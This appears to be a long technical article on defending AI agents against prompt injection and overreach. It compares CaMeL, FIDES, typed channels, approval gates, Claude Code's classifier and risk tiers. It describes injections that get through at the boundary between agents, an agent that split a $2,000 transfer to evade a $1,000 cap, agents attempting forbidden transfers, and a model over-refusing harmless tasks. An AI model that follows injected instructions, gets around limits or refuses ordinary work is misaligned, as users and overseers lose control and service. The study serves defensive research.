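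A planner that gets only yes-or-no answers could still spell out the whole hidden text by asking enough questions. Five answers can distinguish 32 possibilities, enough to identify any letter of the alphabet. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) addresses this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Under FIDES's strictest treatment, the planner couldn't see whether a check of the screen had succeeded, so it couldn't choose what to do next. The paper's design lets the planner read Booleans but limits it to five uses of any one variable and a fixed number of steps.

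Even a short text field can carry an instruction. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a strict description of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and they think an injection is unlikely to get through. A name made of letters, digits and underscores can still hold up to about 179 bits, and "delete_all_tests_before_commit" is exactly 30 characters long. A model might well treat this as just a name, but the format doesn't guarantee that.

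### What CaMeL costs

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known code-then-execute system. Its privileged model writes a Python program, and a special interpreter runs it and records where every value came from. The interpreter can check a security policy before each tool call. For example, it can block an email containing private data if the recipient has no right to read it.

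*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this study and CaMeL. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional jobs, CaMeL lowered the success rate of all five models, by 21.6 points on average. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 points on average, so the other three must have lost about 27. Stronger models seem better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. Even so, the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format so that the programs could parse the results.

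Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks with an adapted version of AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. The success rates in the table are for tasks without an attack or a defence, and each attack rate comes from 949 attempts.

| Model | Task success, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
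| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also lowered task success here, and the drop was again smaller for the two strongest models. Fable 5's baseline is low because it often refused harmless tasks. It may have refused them because the test environment resembled an attack.

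GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this test adding CaMeL would reduce usefulness somewhat for no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in large trials. CaMeL's protection, by contrast, doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is. However, these tests ran without security policies, so they cover attempts to change which actions the agent takes but not attempts to corrupt their contents.

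The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asks the agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents keep the database text in variables and don't follow the instruction in it. But the coordinating agent pastes the summary into its request to a third agent, which treats the whole request as its user's instructions and sends the email. Passing instructions and data between agents separately stopped the remaining attacks, but lowered success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

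*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports less favourable results for CaMeL. On newly generated attack cases, CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of any defence tested, but its task success was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept task success at 90%. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 cases. If there were 40, CaMeL let one attack through and PromptArmor three. That difference is too small to rank their security, but the gap in task success is large.

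A partial version of CaMeL may also give little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested an adaptation that kept a fixed policy derived from the user's request and checked shell commands against it, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. The attack success rate hardly changed. The researchers limit this finding to their adaptation.

### What FIDES costs

FIDES lets the planner choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Every piece of data carries a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Data derived from several sources inherits the restrictions of all of them, so a summary of a trusted memo and an untrusted email is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner may open the variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted, and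 the policy blocks consequential calls that require a trusted context.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. The second column below gives the share of tasks in which the agent must see a tool's output before it can choose the right actions.

| Area | Actions depend on results | Task success, no defence | Task success, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
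| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost the most in banking and messaging, where such tasks are common. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. Other failures came from the model, which mixed up variables or made unnecessary calls. A stronger reasoning model, o1, raised success on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

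The paper's headline claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, meaning an ordinary agent under the same security policies. Across the four areas, FIDES averaged 50.0% and that agent averaged 41.9%. Without the policies, the ordinary agent averaged 84.3%, so a developer who switched from an unprotected agent to FIDES would see task completion fall by about 34 points.

In return, FIDES cut the benchmark's count of successful injections from 160, for the unprotected agent, to three. Costa and colleagues inspected these attacks by hand and revised the counts to 152 and zero. They excluded, among others, attacks that altered some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything, so zero doesn't mean that attackers had no influence. With the policy checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could open a variable containing hostile text and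 keep acting. The tested version left out constrained decoding, which most of the tasks didn't need, so these results provide little evidence about the typed channels.

In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to amounts and dates, which were trusted, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading any descriptions. The benchmark counted this as a success, and no policy blocked it. But if the payment had been the user's rent, the description would have shown that.

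Tasks that leave the choice of action open are also the most exposed to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks, the attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the action open and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. If the user asks an agent to do whatever a message requires, the agent has no independent way to recognise a false instruction.

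Filters can reduce an agent's performance just as much. In the same study, a filter called PIGuard lowered DeepSeek-v4-Pro's success rate on harmless tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. It stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

### Passing numbers and choices between models

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tried to recover some of the lost tasks by letting the privileged model see part of what the quarantined model has read. The quarantined model may send it whole numbers, decimals, Booleans and choices from a list that the developer has vetted, but no free text. They reason that a number can't express an instruction. But a number of unlimited length, or a long enough list of numbers, could encode any text, so they also keep lists short to prevent an attacker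 from hiding a message for the model to decode.

They built three agents with and without this restriction and planted an injection in the text each one reads.

| Agent | Model | Task success without → with defence | Attack success without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0.0% |
| Calendar scheduling (custom test) | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0.0% |
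| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Lite) | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0.0% |

For shopping, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the privileged model receives the number of reviews and the median of each score. For scheduling, the quarantined model converts the other person's emails into a list of time slots. Neither agent performed measurably worse, because a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything it needs to decide.

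A bug report is harder to compress into a form. The bug-fixing agent receives a category such as "off-by-one bug", an estimate of the repair's size, and the files and line numbers that look suspicious, but not the user's explanation of what went wrong. Its success rate fell by 23.3 points. The form worked least well in this case, even though it took considerable testing to design.

Zero attack success here means that no injected instruction took effect. Jacob and colleagues don't count false information as an attack, and they acknowledge that an adversary could still mislead the agent with well-typed answers. A false bug report could direct the agent to the wrong lines of code. In shopping, using the median score limits the damage because one fake review among 20 can barely move it. But an attacker who writes 11 of the 20 reviews controls the score.

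### Counting the approvals an agent no longer needs

Task success may be an unfair measure of these defences. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that many real agents already ask a person before any consequential action. Benchmarks let an undefended agent act without asking, as if a person had approved everything, but count a defended agent's blocked action as a failure. A fairer comparison would also count how often each agent has to ask, so they measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals and the total number of approvals across its completed tasks.

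Even a basic system of trust labels cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss in task success. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner what the policies are, so that it can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced approvals overall by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, a second security benchmark, but no task in WASP required the agent to read untrusted text before choosing its actions.

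When a policy blocks a call, *APPA* (2026) has software search the organisation's registered workflows and lines of authority for a permitted way to continue, so the model doesn't have to guess at a new plan.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse it once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. But if the email also contains a hidden eleventh job that she doesn't notice, her endorsement authorises that one too. A request to approve the eleventh action would at least have shown it to her.

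## Free proposals with a check before execution

Many products let an agent propose any action but require approval in a separate step before the action takes effect. The agent can still express every useful action, so coverage stays high, but safety depends on how well the approval step works. An approval request protects a user only if she notices what is wrong with it.

### An £800 refund from draft to undo

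Suppose the furniture shop removes its £500 mask and lets the assistant propose refunds of any size. A customer writes that her £800 table arrived broken. The assistant reads the order, looks at her photographs and drafts a refund of £800. Mistakes in a draft do no harm, and the assistant can correct any it notices on rereading. But the draft reflects only what the assistant believes, which may include a false claim.

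The shop's software then previews which card would receive the money and how much the shop would have refunded on the table in total. If an employee already refunded the table by phone yesterday, the preview shows £1,600 going back for an £800 table. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), which describes an interface for business agents, credits its preview step with catching errors before any record changes. A preview can't confirm that the table broke, however.

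Next, a rule check applies the shop's policy, rejecting any refund larger than the price paid and sending anything above £500 to an employee. However, it would pass a dishonest claim for £480. At the approval gate, the employee can open the photographs and notice that they show a different table, or she can click "approve" without opening them.

When the refund runs, the software should pay exactly what she approved. If the agent has changed the amount or the card since then, the refund needs a new approval. The software should also check again for earlier refunds, because a colleague may have refunded the customer while the request was waiting.

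The shop can't reverse the refund by itself once the money reaches the customer's bank, so nearly all the safeguards for a large refund have to come before execution.

### Observing what a command does

The shop can preview a refund easily because everyone knows what a refund does. A shell command may do things that aren't visible in its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes. The command removes only the build files in one project but also the source code and its history in another, and a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

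The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox and runs the command there with the network switched off. It records file changes, password reads and attempted connections, and gives a short report to a separate model. If that model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason so the agent can try something safer.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of coding tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a legitimate request causes harm, such as leaking a password, if the agent carries it out carelessly. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the tool the user asks for secretly destroys a file. Each has a harmless version with the same request and command.

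| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode, with other companies' models | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS (agent sees changes afterwards and can undo them) | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode row used non-Anthropic models for both the agent and the reviewer, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. A fairer comparison kept both models and the Claude Code program the same and replaced only the approval step with Caper's. Harm on the hidden-harm tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

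Seeing the code's actual effects mainly helped the reviewer avoid false alarms. When the same model had to predict the effects from the code, only 3.9% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it saw the actual effects, it blocked 1.0% of those twins.

YoloFS relied on the agent to undo its own mistakes. In 36 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did 1.5 points worse than having no approval at all. Wu and colleagues explain the gap by noting that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it, but a gap this small from single runs could be chance.

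Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. The furniture shop can't test a refund by actually paying it, so it would need a stand-in for the payment service. A hostile program could also do nothing harmful while Caper monitors it and cause damage later. Neither set of tasks tested for this.

### Fixed rules

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for approval checks, in which rules that forbid actions come first, rules that permit them come second, and a person decides the remaining cases. Fixed rules take few resources to run, give the same answer every time and, unlike human reviewers, aren't affected by fatigue. In four weeks of business use, the rules in *Agent-First Tool API* needlessly raised the risk level of 23 of 1,247 operations that changed data (1.8%), according to its developers.

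A rule checks only what its author wrote into it. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave agents a payment tool, a limit of $1,000 per transfer and an explicit ban on splitting payments to get around it. When asked to send $2,000, one agent made two transfers of $1,000. A check applied to each transfer separately would approve both, while a cap on the total might block two genuine payments for different purchases.

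Users also write rules that are too loose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed every Python or Node program, which in practice permits nearly anything.

### People

A person reviewing an agent's action can consider context that the rules don't cover, but only if she reads the request. Anthropic first found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the rate had risen to 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

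In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic was using the result to promote an automatic alternative. An engineer whose own production database was at stake would probably check more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss because the stakes were equally low at the start, though testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the rest.

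Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that failures of user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than trust. A product that widens an agent's permissions after a run of approvals could therefore be doing so because the user was tired.

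Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three ways of checking an agent's actions before execution, in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. When a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to a person, people blocked 53.9%. The model had referred all seven, so a person had approved every overreaching action that went through.

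In the third group, people first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 40%. They set 81% of the rules to "ask" instead of deciding in advance with "allow" or "never", and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why this group was more permissive. Some of the excessive actions were also mild. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only about a third of those asked to approve every action let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

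### A second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a model, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions before they run. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without this check. For shell commands and most other actions, the model, a classifier, decides whether to block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly.

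The classifier has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions where the agent had gone too far. Because the set is so small, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

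In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) stress-tests auto mode with requests that are ambiguous in this way.

In a shop where harmful proposals are rare, a gate with these error rates could block mostly harmless ones. Suppose 10 of the assistant's 10,000 proposals are harmful. The gate, which misses 17% of harmful proposals and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, would stop about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless ones. An employee could review those 48 far more carefully than all 10,000, but five out of six would be false alarms, so she might start to ignore the alarms.

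Adding human approval to an automated check helps little if the person approves commands without reviewing them carefully. In Anthropic's experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users of the two modes may have been doing different work, so the gate may not account for the whole difference. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

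According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What the reviewer sees

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but a plan gives the user something to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a single raw command, which gives the reviewer less information than a plan or a list of changes to a file.

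Even an exact description of an agent's next step may not show what is wrong with that step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

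Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
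| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. Its advantage over the log was an estimated 7.9 points after adjustment, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers with the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the harmful proposals, in a short session where half the proposals were bad. A reviewer who sees only one bad proposal in a thousand would probably do worse.

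A summary also has to come from a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues built theirs from a record of what the tools did, because a mistaken or manipulated agent could describe its own action wrongly. Software can easily write such a summary when the action has definite fields. For the broken table, the employee might see "Refund £800 to the card used for this order; reason: broken table; earlier refunds on this item: none". She can check each part in a few seconds.

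If the assistant proposed a 200-line script instead, she would have to work out what it does, and she would learn almost nothing from a prompt that showed only "python3 refund.py". So a system that lets an agent propose freely often still needs the final action in a restricted form, such as a typed refund request.

### Agents that stop by themselves

A check before execution has fewer bad proposals to catch if the agent stops when it is unsure. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving agents an explicit option to quit makes them safer. They ran 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 scenarios, in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The requests are innocent but leave out important details. Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

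On average, telling the models that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. A firmer prompt, which required them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. These average effects varied widely between models, as these results for the firmer prompt show.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72.2% |
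| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.0% |

The six commercial models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight ones changed much less. Claude 4 Sonnet could quit most of its tasks with almost no loss in helpfulness because it had been handling them badly. But every scenario was designed to be risky, so the study can't show how often the firmer prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work. All of these models are at least a year old.

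*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors. It compares situations where the agent can safely do what the user asked with situations where doing it would itself cause the harm. If a user asks a smart-home agent to switch off whatever she doesn't need overnight, it can leave the refrigerator on. If she asks it to switch off every device in the house, obeying would spoil the food, so it should warn her or suggest something else.

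In the benchmark, 20 models each chose their next action at 1,249 such decision points. When a safe way existed, the leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases and rarely refused. When none existed and they should have stopped, they acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases. Other general-purpose open-weight models acted unsafely in 12–22% of cases with a safe way and 58–83% of cases without one. Models specially tuned for safety refused more often than other open-weight models even when a safe way existed.

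Models also did badly when the researchers removed a check before execution. Of 86 cases where a model had acted safely in the original situation, 45 became unsafe. In one example, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company went ahead once the user had authorised it in advance and was no longer available. Some people would count that as consent. In other cases the model may have done the same thing as before, which was safe only because someone would have reviewed it. In either case, a developer who removes a check can't assume the model will become more careful to compensate.

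The test covers only the agent's next step. A panel of three models judged safety. In a validation sample, a larger panel agreed with people on 79% of actions. The leading models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which now have successors.

### What an agent says, attempts and brings about

An agent that explains a rule correctly may still try to break it. In their payment test, Yu and colleagues separately measured whether a model's words broke the policy, whether it attempted a forbidden transfer, and whether such a transfer took effect. Llama 3.1 70B never recommended a violation when it could only write text. When it had the payment tool and the scenario required some arithmetic, it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases if the software blocked such transfers. If the software let them through, 41% of cases ended in a completed violation.

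The two percentages come from separate runs, so they don't mean that half of the attempts failed. The paper's abstract also overstates the contrast between words and actions. It reports perfect compliance in text, but Mistral 7B's text responses broke the policy in up to 18% of cases, depending on the kind of scenario. Both models are old, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents.

The three measures are still worth recording separately. If the furniture shop counts only the money it lost, an assistant that proposes fifty forbidden refunds, all rejected, looks as safe as one that proposes none. The shop should know about these attempts because a later one might get past the gate. A mask would have hidden them by changing each refund to a permitted amount.

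Claude Code treats actions blocked by its classifier as a warning. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user.

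## How developers match constraints to risk tiers

Claude Code lets its agent edit project files freely but checks its shell commands, and the furniture shop allows an £80 refund but sends an £800 one to an employee. Both use *risk tiers*, classes of actions that get the same restrictions because their consequences are similar. Tiers save a developer from judging every action separately, but they work only if the actions in each tier do have similar consequences.

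### Sorting the refund assistant's actions

The developer first lists everything the agent can do, including things nobody wants it to do. A list of tool names isn't enough, because a tool called "update order" may also be able to delete orders. The developer then rates each action for severity, reach, reversibility and exposure to untrusted text. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant can take five kinds of action. Some customers pay by bank transfer, so the shop keeps their account details for refunds.

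| Action | Likely harm from one mistake | Reach | Can the shop undo it? | Influence of outsiders' text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for an employee to send | The employee wastes a few minutes | One employee | Yes | The customer's message shapes the draft |
| Answer a question directly | The customer relies on wrong information | One customer | Partly, with a correction | The customer's message shapes the answer |
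| Refund up to £50 | The shop loses up to £50 | One order | Only if the customer cooperates | The customer makes the claim and gains from it |
| Refund over £500 | The shop loses the price of an expensive item | One order | Only if the customer cooperates | The customer makes the claim and gains from it |
| Change bank details | Refunds go to a thief | All later refunds to that customer | The record, but not the payments | A thief may have written the request |

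Changing a customer's bank details belongs in the top risk tier because every later refund to that customer goes to the new account. A rating based only on immediate effects would put it near the bottom, since the change itself moves no money. An answer sent directly to a customer ranks above a draft with identical wording because no employee reads it first.

The risk rating for answers assumes the assistant can read only this customer's orders. If it could read everyone's, one answer could reveal another customer's address, and the shop would have to rate answers as much riskier. A developer therefore has to rate each action together with the assistant's permissions.

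To turn these ratings into a single tier, the shop can start with the largest loss that one action could cause. If the shop could easily absorb that loss, the action stays in a low tier. If not, the action moves up when the shop can't undo it or when an outsider's text can trigger it. This rule is more workable than averaging the ratings, which could lower the tier for a severe and permanent harm, such as telling a stalker where a customer lives, because it affects only one person. It is also more workable than using the worst rating, which would put a £5 refund in the top tier because the shop can't take the money back.

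| Tier | Actions | Output form | Permissions | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts and answers | Free text | Read this customer's orders and reply only to this customer | An employee sends the drafts; answers go out directly |
| 2 | Refunds up to £50 | An item and a reason, each from a short list | Pay only by the original payment method, within set totals | Software checks the price and earlier refunds |
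| 3 | Refunds over £500 | The same form, as a proposal | No power to pay | An employee looks at the evidence and approves |
| 4 | Changes to bank details | Hand-off only | No access to the record | An employee phones the customer on a number already on file |

The table leaves out refunds between £50 and £500. The shop should put them in tier 3 while the assistant is new and move them down only when it has evidence that they are safe.

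A higher risk tier doesn't always have a narrower output form. Large refunds use the same form as small ones, and only the permissions and the gate change. A narrower form would do little for an £800 refund, because the shop is mainly unsure whether the table really broke.

### What published schemes rate

Developers can draw on existing guidance when they rate risk. In *A practical guide to building agents*, OpenAI tells them to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) provides four yes-or-no labels for tools. OWASP, a software security organisation, includes *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* in a list of security risks. Singapore's government published a framework for companies that use agents, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

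| Scheme | What it assesses | Who makes the assessment | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each tool | The agent's developer | Extra checks or a person's approval |
| Model Context Protocol | Each tool | Whoever wrote the tool's server | Each agent application decides, usually by asking the user to confirm |
| OWASP | Whether the agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | The agent's developer | Fewer functions and permissions, and approval for high-impact actions |
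| Singapore | The whole use of the agent | The organisation that deploys it | Limits on tools and data, and approval at set points |

OpenAI's guide lists factors for rating a tool's risk, including whether the tool only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Exposure to untrusted text isn't among them, so a tool that reads strangers' emails could get a low rating because it changes nothing. The guide also sets no boundary between medium and high risk, so a developer has to decide, for example, what counts as a large refund.

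The protocol's labels do cover exposure. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether an application can safely repeat the call, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. A tool without labels is treated as the worst case on all four. However, the person who writes the labels may know nothing about the business that will use the tool. "Destructive" here means deleting or overwriting something rather than adding to it, so a server's author could reasonably label an £800 refund as non-destructive because it adds a payment to the records. The author could also give that label to an email that discloses a customer's address. The label for outside contact would still flag the email, but none of the four covers money or privacy.

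In OpenAI's scheme, a high-risk rating mainly adds a check. By default, its software runs checks while the agent keeps working, but the guide suggests that a high-risk rating should make the agent pause for the check. A refund needs this pause because a check that finishes after the payment can't stop it.

OWASP puts more weight on narrowing what the agent can do. If an agent needs to save text to a file, OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files instead of a shell that could run any command. It also describes an assistant that summarises a user's email and is tricked by a message into forwarding private information. The developer could guard against this with a tool that only reads mail, an account permission that only allows reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on each message. The first two options still let the assistant do its whole job, because summarising email never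 involves sending any. Functions an agent doesn't need are therefore the easiest to remove.

OWASP (2026) describes the newer edition of its list as drawing on thousands of real security incidents. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in that edition as practitioners judged the threat had grown considerably, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

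Singapore's framework starts with how an agent is used, so the same tool can call for different limits in a shop and a hospital. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the framework's factors as the domain's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of actions, the level of autonomy and the complexity of the task. The framework restricts agents and adds approvals. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* explains that it advises companies to give an agent the minimum tools and data and to define standard operating procedures. A fixed procedure limits the order of an agent's steps as well as its choice of tools.

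Singapore's IMDA updated its governance framework for agentic AI on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds case studies and covers automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This bias matters for any tier that relies on human approval.

### Tested rollback as the dividing line

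Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, give a more formal version for agents that run computer networks and online services. They divide the permitted repairs, M, into a low-risk set and a high-risk set:

M = M_low ∪ M_high.

Low-risk actions have a well-tested *rollback*, a way to return the system to its earlier state. High-risk actions have lasting side effects, such as permanent changes to settings or database structure. Each organisation has to define the boundary between the two in a policy that software enforces, not just in the model's prompt.

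The agent then chooses the permitted action with the lowest value of

Impact(a) + λ × Risk(a),

provided that the action passes the gate. Impact and risk are both losses, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily risk counts. Suppose an online checkout becomes slow after an update, and the agent can switch off the new feature, restart the servers or restructure the database. With invented values, the choice depends on λ.

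| Action | Impact | Risk | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Restart the servers | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Restructure the database | 1 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

If a developer gives risk little weight, the agent prefers to restructure the database. But if the policy requires approval for high-risk actions and nobody has approved this one, the gate blocks it, however low its total. The agent switches off the feature instead.

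Impact also has to include the harm from leaving the fault in place. If it counted only the disruption from the repair, doing nothing would have zero impact and zero risk, and an agent with that option would never repair anything.

Tested rollback is a good dividing line between risk tiers for servers, because engineers can rehearse many repairs and undo them. It suits the furniture shop less well, because the shop can't reliably take back even a £5 refund. All refunds would be high-risk unless the shop made an exception for small losses. Rollback is also harder for some parts of a computer system than for others. Switching visitors to a spare web server is usually safe if the server stores nothing, but changing which copy of a database accepts new records can lose recent ones or put them in the wrong order.

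For changes to a network, Bilal and colleagues add a risk score:

Risk(change) = α × Blast + β × Novelty + γ × (1 − Coverage).

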